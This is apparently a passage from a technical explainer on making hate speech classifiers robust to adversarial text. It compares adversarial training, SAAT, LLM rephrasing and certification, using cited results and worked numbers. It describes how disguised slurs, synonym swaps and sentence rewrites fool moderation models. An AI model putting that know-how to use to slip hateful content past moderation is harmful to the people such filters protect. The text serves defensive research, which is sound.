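Developers can train a classifier on the disguised texts that defeat it. Adversarial training approximates the min-max problem by searching for the worst allowed version of each training text and then adjusting the weights to lower the loss on it. Developers can also use certification to try to prove that no allowed version changes the classifier's decision. How well either method protects the classifier depends on which changes are allowed.

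### One round of adversarial training

The toy classifier from the first section starts at −2 and adds 3 for the slur, 1 for the group's name and 0 for the placeholder that replaces unknown words. Suppose a training post contains the group's name and the slur, and its allowed set has two members, the original and a version with the slur disguised. Their losses are 0.13 and 1.31, so the search picks the disguised version. The training program keeps the label "hateful" and updates each weight by the rule for logistic regression:

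new weight = old weight + step size × (label − score) × count

Here the label is 1 for a hateful text and 0 for any other, and the count is how often the word occurs. The disguised post has a score of 0.27. An update with a step size of 1, far larger than usual, raises the starting value from −2 to −1.27, the weight of the group's name from 1 to 1.73, and the weight of the placeholder from 0 to 0.73. The post's total is now 1.19 and its score is 0.77, so the classifier flags it.

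The update also causes false alarms. A harmless post that names the group next to an unusual surname gets the same 0.77, and the group's name alone now gets 0.61. Training on harmless posts that mention the group will lower the name's weight again. But training can't teach the classifier to tell the disguised slur from the surname, because it replaces both with the same placeholder. A classifier that reads letters or fragments of words could learn the difference.

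The program does this for every training text and goes through the collection several times. It has to repeat the search each time because an update can change which version is worst. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured an average of 0.7 seconds per altered text for TextFooler and 0.15 seconds for DeepWordBug. At 0.7 seconds, one pass through the 1.48 million Wikipedia comments in a training set that Bespalov and colleagues used would take 12 days.

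Developers therefore take shortcuts. In one, which Dyrmishi and colleagues call adversarial retraining, the developer runs the attack once, adds its output to the original data and trains again. In another, adversarial fine-tuning, the classifier trains first on ordinary texts and then only on altered ones. Researchers use these names loosely. Bespalov and colleagues call their procedure adversarial training, but they generate the altered texts only once, after a period of ordinary training, which is closer to retraining.

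### Retraining against ToxicTrap

Bespalov and colleagues retrained the three classifiers that their ToxicTrap attack had fooled. The table gives ToxicTrap's success rate before and after retraining, and the F1 score, averaged over the labels, on unaltered texts.

| Classifier | Attacks used for retraining | ToxicTrap's success | F1 on unaltered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, two labels | ToxicTrap | 99.3% → 60.3% | 0.823 → 0.823 |
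| Comments, several labels at once | ToxicTrap | 98.8% → 71.7% | 0.587 → 0.594 |
| Tweets | ToxicTrap | 72.2% → 11.2% | 0.730 → 0.738 |
| Tweets | five other attacks | 72.2% → 6.1% | 0.730 → 0.685 |

Retraining on ToxicTrap's adversarial examples did not lower the classifiers' scores on unaltered text, but both comment classifiers remained easy to fool. On the tweets, the attacks that still succeeded changed an average of 33% of the words, up from 19%, so some of the altered tweets may no longer mean what they did. The altered texts used for training can also change meaning, yet they keep their original labels. If the attack has replaced a slur with a neutral word, the classifier learns to flag the neutral word.

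In the last row, the tweet classifier resisted ToxicTrap, an attack it had not trained on, but it had trained on almost every kind of single change that ToxicTrap makes. The test therefore mainly shows that the classifier could handle new combinations of those changes. The five attacks it had trained on were versions of A2T, TextFooler, PWWS, DeepWordBug and TextBugger. ToxicTrap takes synonyms from a word's 20 nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors. A2T also uses 20 neighbours from the same kind of table, and TextFooler uses 50. ToxicTrap's character changes are nearly the same as TextBugger's.

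This version also did worse on ordinary tweets. Its average recall over the three labels fell from 0.71 to 0.64, a loss that the attack success rate does not measure.

Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) had earlier met the same difficulty in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*. They compiled a list of 50,000 words associated with toxic comments and disguised them by scrambling letters, inserting lookalike characters or substituting similarly spelled words. They also copied harmless phrases from each comment to its end. Training on texts altered this way helped against the attack but lowered performance on unaltered texts. They point out that a developer would have to guess which words an attacker will disguise. There may also be no general pattern to learn, because swapping two letters affects each word's fragments differently.

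One alternative was a program that predicts the original word from its letters and context before the classifier scores the text. Context matters because a word like "duck" can be an ordinary noun or a disguised curse. The program's designers need to know what kinds of character change to expect, but not which words the attacker will choose. The program handled disguised words better than several other methods, though it remained vulnerable to added harmless phrases. BERT had different weaknesses, and combining it with the program drew on the strengths of both.

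Kurita and colleagues also checked whether their alterations made comments less toxic. Ten people rated original or altered versions of 200 comments, and the difference was not statistically significant. The original got the higher toxicity rating in 14% of cases. Only half of the comments were toxic, so if all those cases were in the toxic half, more than a quarter of the toxic comments became less toxic.

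### Misspellings and synonyms as training data

Synonym attacks take longer to run than misspelling attacks, so training only on misspellings would save time if it protected against both. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether it does on offensive tweets, among other texts. They trained DistilBERT for one pass on ordinary tweets and four passes on altered ones. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent.

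| Altered training texts | Unaltered tweets | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 11.6 | 18.5 |
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 77.1 | 19.2 | 28.0 |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 78.5 | 43.2 | 45.0 |

Training on misspellings improved the classifier's performance against TextFooler about a quarter as much as training on TextFooler's own output did. Against PWWS, the other synonym attack, the improvement was about a third as large. Even 20 passes of training on misspellings did not close the gap. Inside the classifier, the vectors of TextFooler's versions of the offensive tweets were about twice as spread out as those of DeepWordBug's misspelled versions, so the misspellings left much of the region TextFooler reaches uncovered.

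A spelling and grammar checker removed 87% of DeepWordBug's successful attacks but only 7% of TextFooler's, which is a good reason to run such a checker before the classifier. The study did not test whether a classifier trained on synonyms would withstand misspellings. That question matters at least as much for hate speech, because people misspell slurs to disguise them.

TextFooler's advantage may also be smaller than it looks. When Herel and colleagues attacked a hate speech classifier with TextFooler, fewer than half of the successful attacks on tweets kept the original meaning. If the same is true here, a classifier trained on TextFooler's output is scored as correct for calling some tweets offensive when they no longer are.

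### Searching among word vectors

A developer can avoid the slow search through texts by changing the token vectors instead. Tran, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *HABERTOR*, did this for a hate speech classifier trained on 1.4 million comments from Yahoo's news and finance sites. Their starting point is a method that needs only one gradient calculation. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the token vectors, the perturbation is

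δ = ε × g / ‖g‖₂

where ‖g‖₂ is the length of g. The formula moves the vectors a distance ε in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In the linear example from the second section, with w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5) and ε = 0.2, this gives δ = (−0.18, 0.09) and raises the loss from 0.201 to 0.299. The earlier search reached 0.341 because each number could move by the full 0.2, whereas here 0.2 limits the length of the whole step.

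Tran and colleagues replace the single ε with a separate value for each number in the vector. The program learns these values within a preset range, and an extra term in the loss rewards larger ones. The perturbations make training slower but don't slow the scoring of posts, since the finished classifier doesn't use them.

The one-step shortcut saved time when Zhang and colleagues trained on HSOL, the tweets that Davidson and colleagues collected. Ordinary training took 15 minutes, training with one gradient step took 28, and training with projected gradient descent took 158. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and usually finds a higher loss. Zhang and colleagues then ran a white-box attack that changes words.

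| Training method | Accuracy under attack | Recall under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| One gradient step | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Several gradient steps | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| SAAT, Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.87 | 0.77 |

Training with several gradient steps raised accuracy by four points, but the share of hateful tweets the classifier caught fell from 49% to 9%. A classifier that rarely flags anything gets most tweets right when few are hateful, and small changes seldom alter its decisions. Such a classifier resembles the constant one produced by training against an unlimited set. Higher accuracy under attack is therefore poor evidence that a hate speech classifier has become more useful.

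### Rare hateful posts and SAAT

Zhang and colleagues designed SAAT, short for semantic aggregated adversarial training, for collections in which hateful posts are rare. Their argument that larger weights for those posts lead to overfitting, mentioned in the second section, rests on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of classifiers could fit labels assigned by coin tosses. A family that can fit random labels can also fit accidents of the training data, so its training loss may say little about new posts. Their upper bound is

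complexity ≤ (√(sum of ωᵢ²) / N) × (B + Lε)

where ωᵢ is the weight of post i, N is the number of posts, B limits the classifier's output on unaltered posts, and L limits how fast the output changes as the vectors move.

This bound is the product of two factors, one that depends on the weights and one that depends on ε, the size of the allowed changes. The weights in the second section's example make the first factor about 2.3 times as large. If B is 1 and L is 2, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the second factor from 1.2 to 2. Together these changes make the bound 3.8 times as large, and returning it to its original value would take about 15 times as many posts.

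The remedy comes from a second bound, for a linear classifier and posts whose vectors form one bell-shaped cluster per label:

error rate under attack ≤ ‖w‖²σ² / (γ − ‖w‖ε)²

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, σ is the spread of a cluster, and γ is the margin at the cluster's centre, which must be larger than ‖w‖ε. With ‖w‖ = 1, σ = 0.3 and ε = 0.5, the bound is 0.36 for a margin of 1 and 0.09 for a margin of 1.5. SAAT therefore trains the classifier to draw posts with the same label together and to move the two clusters apart.

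Zhang and colleagues tested SAAT with and without this step under word-level attacks. The step raised accuracy from 0.61 to 0.80 on both HateXplain and OLID (a collection of offensive tweets), and from 0.50 to 0.65 on Latent Hatred. On ToxiGen, the collection of mostly implicit machine-written hate, accuracy barely changed, from 0.579 to 0.583. ToxiGen's texts contain fewer hateful keywords than those in the other collections and repeat much the same vocabulary, which may leave less for SAAT to separate.

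The supplement also compares SAAT with seven other hate speech classifiers on eight datasets.

| Attack | Datasets on which SAAT had the highest accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| White-box character changes | 7 of 8 |
| TextBugger | 5 of 8 |
| HotFlip | 5 of 8 |
| TextFooler | 3 of 8 |
| BAE | 1 of 8 |

SAAT's lead under the white-box character attack was sometimes very large. On HSOL its accuracy was 0.79, and no rival exceeded 0.50. But under TextFooler on OLID its accuracy was only 0.34, while the best rival, an older neural network, reached 0.57. SAAT detected 11% of the offensive tweets in that test, and the rival detected 48%. SAAT's accuracy on OLID was 0.80 under the other word-level attack, so its good result against one word-level attack did not carry over to the other.

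Some of SAAT's wins are too narrow to mean much. Under TextBugger on HSOL, it scored 0.605 and the best competing method scored 0.598, but results on that dataset typically varied by about 0.02 between training runs. Counting the losses under BAE overstates their importance, because BAE seldom fooled any of the classifiers.

### Rephrasing the input before scoring it

A classifier trained on known attacks can still miss new ones. Chai and colleagues (December 2025) try to avoid this by having a language model, Llama, write N rephrasings of each incoming post. The classifier scores the post and all its rephrasings, and the system flags the post if the average score exceeds a threshold. For example, if a disguised threat scores 0.1 and its four rephrasings score 0.8 each, the average is 0.66, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5.

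The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker's version means the same as the original post, so faithful rephrasings of one are also faithful rephrasings of the other. The second is that the classifier recognised the original and generally does well on varied texts.

Chai and colleagues then prove a lower bound. Let μ be the expected score of texts with this meaning, σ² the variance of those scores and t the threshold. Then

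probability of a correct decision ≥ 1 − σ² / ((N + 1)(μ − t)²)

The proof uses the variance of an average, which is σ²/(N + 1), and Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average is far from its expected value. If μ is 0.7, σ is 0.3 and t is 0.5, the bound with no rephrasings is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The bound rises to 0.775 with nine rephrasings and 0.978 with 99.

The variance falls this quickly only if the scores are uncorrelated, but rephrasings of one post by one model are likely to share words and mistakes, which would make their scores correlated. If the correlation between any two scores is 0.5, the variance of the average never falls below half of σ², so the bound in this example stays negative however many rephrasings the model writes. The proof also treats the attacker's version as an ordinary text with that meaning, although the attacker chose it because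 it scores low.

The expected score for a given meaning must also be on the correct side of the threshold, which good performance on most texts doesn't guarantee. If the classifier misses a certain kind of implicit hate and gives it an average score of 0.3, below the threshold, averaging over more rephrasings only makes the wrong decision more certain.

Rephrasing may also fail to preserve a hateful meaning. Chai and colleagues chose Llama because many advanced models refuse to work with harmful content. A model that complies may still soften the text, or take a euphemism for a threat literally. Suppose rephrasings that stay hateful score 0.9 and softened ones score 0.2. The average score of many rephrasings then exceeds 0.5 only if more than 43% of them stay hateful. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, people judged only 35% to 44% of whole-sentence rewrites to be as hateful as the originals.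 An attack had selected those rewrites for evading a classifier, which favours softened texts, so ordinary rephrasings probably do better, but no independent test seems to show how much better.

Chai and colleagues judge a defence by its worst and average performance over a set of attacks. If P(a) is the performance under attack a, these are the minimum and the expected value of P(a). This worst case is taken over attacks, whereas the robust risk takes the worst allowed version of each text. The experiments use four attacks: DeepWordBug, TFAdjusted, a sentence-rewriting attack called TREPAT, and ExplainDrive, which changes the words and characters that matter most to the classifier.

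The main results are for tweets labelled as rumours or not. Chai and colleagues also tested extremist posts and hate speech, but the hate speech collection had only 998 texts, 100 of them for testing. The table shows attack success rates on the rumour tweets, and the average is over the four attacks.

| Defence | Worst of the four attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BERT) | 75.0% | 58.4% |
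| Adversarial training | 63.4% | 50.6% |
| A language model cleans the text once | 34.5% | 23.7% |
| Rephrasing and averaging, one classifier | 31.9% | 21.9% |
| Rephrasing and averaging, five classifiers | 19.7% | 15.5% |

For a single classifier, most of the improvement comes from having a language model rewrite the text once. Averaging over several rephrasings lowers the worst attack success rate by less than three more percentage points. Against TREPAT, which itself rewrites sentences, averaging does slightly worse than cleaning the text once: the attack succeeds 23.3% of the time instead of 19.8%.

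The full detector uses five classifiers and learns how much weight to give each score. It starts by giving less weight to rephrasings on which the classifiers disagree and to classifiers whose scores vary a lot between rephrasings. Developers train the classifiers and the weighting in turn, on separate data that includes altered texts. When Chai and colleagues tested the detector on ExplainDrive without training it on that data, the attack succeeded 13.2% of the time. The rate was 30.7% with BERT as the only classifier, but only 14.2% with all five classifiers and no starting rule for the weights, so having several classifiers mattered much more than the starting rule.

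This second experiment seems to have tested all the defences on the same set of altered texts, prepared in advance. Those texts do not test the defences against an attacker who queries the finished detector to find a text whose rephrasings also score low.

### What a certificate proves

Certified robustness requires a proof for the whole allowed set, which a partial search cannot provide. The proof is easy for a classifier that adds one weight per word. The 20-word text from the fourth section has 10 possible replacements for each word, which gives about 6.7 × 10^20 versions. The lowest total any version can have is the sum of the lowest weights at each position, which a program can find by looking up 220 weights. If this total passes the threshold, the classifier flags every version.

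Certifying a neural network requires interval bounds, which Jia et al. and Huang et al. both applied to text in 2019. For each position in the text, a program finds the lowest and highest value that each number in the word vector can take over all allowed words. It then uses these ranges to calculate lower and upper bounds on the result of every step in the network. If the lower bound on the final score passes the threshold, the post is certified.

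These intervals can be too wide. Suppose an allowed replacement can give a number a inside the network any value from 1 to 3. The next layer computes a and 4 − a, and the last layer adds the two and subtracts 3. The result is always 1, so a classifier that flags every result above 0 always flags the post. But the interval calculation treats the two numbers as independent and uses the minimum of each, which is 1. This gives a lower bound of 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, which is too low to certify the post. Developers therefore train the network to have a small loss at the bound, which favours weights that keep the intervals narrow.

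Another approach certifies a vote over random variants of the text. Chai and colleagues describe methods that replace words with random synonyms or mask them, and then calculate a lower confidence limit for the share of variants with a given label. Suppose a program hides 16 of a post's 20 words at random, and the classifier flags 970 of 1,000 such variants. Allowing for sampling error, it would flag at least 95% of all possible variants. An attacker who replaces d words can affect only the variants in which at least one of them is visible:

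| Words replaced | Variants that show a replaced word | Lowest possible share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 75% |
| 2 | 37% | 58% |
| 3 | 51% | 44% |

The majority vote therefore flags the post after any two replacements, but the proof does not cover three. Chai and colleagues object that random masking treats all words alike, while attackers choose the words that matter most. The guarantee here holds whichever two words the attacker picks, but their objection explains why the certified number of words may be small, since a few influential words can decide the vote.

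Masking has a more basic problem with hate speech, because a post may be hateful only because of one slur, and that slur is visible in only 20% of the variants. A classifier that flags 95% of the variants must be flagging fragments without the slur, and may also flag harmless posts with similar wording. The certificate also covers replacing any two words with any others, so it guarantees a wrong answer when the replacements make the post harmless. Limiting the replacements to a list of synonyms reduces this problem, but then the certificate depends on the list.

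A certificate covers only the alterations in its set. A certificate for word replacements does not cover an added sentence or a slur split in two by a space. Text-CRS, a 2024 method that Chai and colleagues list, extends random sampling to deleted, inserted and reordered words. Sentence rewrites that keep the same meaning are still much harder to describe as a set that a program can bound.

Certificates should also be compared with ordinary errors, since a classifier that flags every text would be certified on every hateful post. Developers should therefore report the share of texts that are both correctly classified and certified, separately for hateful and harmless posts. That share can be low even if the classifier resists most attacks, because the bound may be too loose to prove that it does.

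### Hard examples that people write

People can also write new texts that a classifier gets wrong and add them to the training data. GAHD, a German collection of about 11,000 examples, comes from this kind of work. Researchers often call such collections adversarial too, but a newly written post has no original x, so there is no allowed set A(x), no highest loss within it and nothing to certify. The share of attempts that fool the classifier also depends on how inventive the writers are, so it is not comparable with an attack success rate.

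Such a collection changes the definition's training distribution D by giving more weight to rare texts that are difficult for the classifier. Adversarial training instead keeps the original texts and searches the allowed changes to each one for those that cause errors. Writers can supply implicit hate, counter-speech and unfamiliar topics that no list of synonyms or misspellings would produce. They can also write two nearly identical texts with different labels, which teaches a classifier not to ignore the small changes that separate them. Training on allowed alterations can't teach this, because it gives every altered text the label of its original.

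The writers chose these examples to fool a particular classifier, and a later one may label them correctly or fail on others. Even if a disguise appears in a few hundred of the training examples, it may still fool the classifier when applied to words that the writers did not use. Developers can combine the two methods by treating each new example as an original text and searching its allowed set during training. People would then have to check a sample of the altered versions, since changing a single word can change the correct label of an example close to the line between hateful and harmless.
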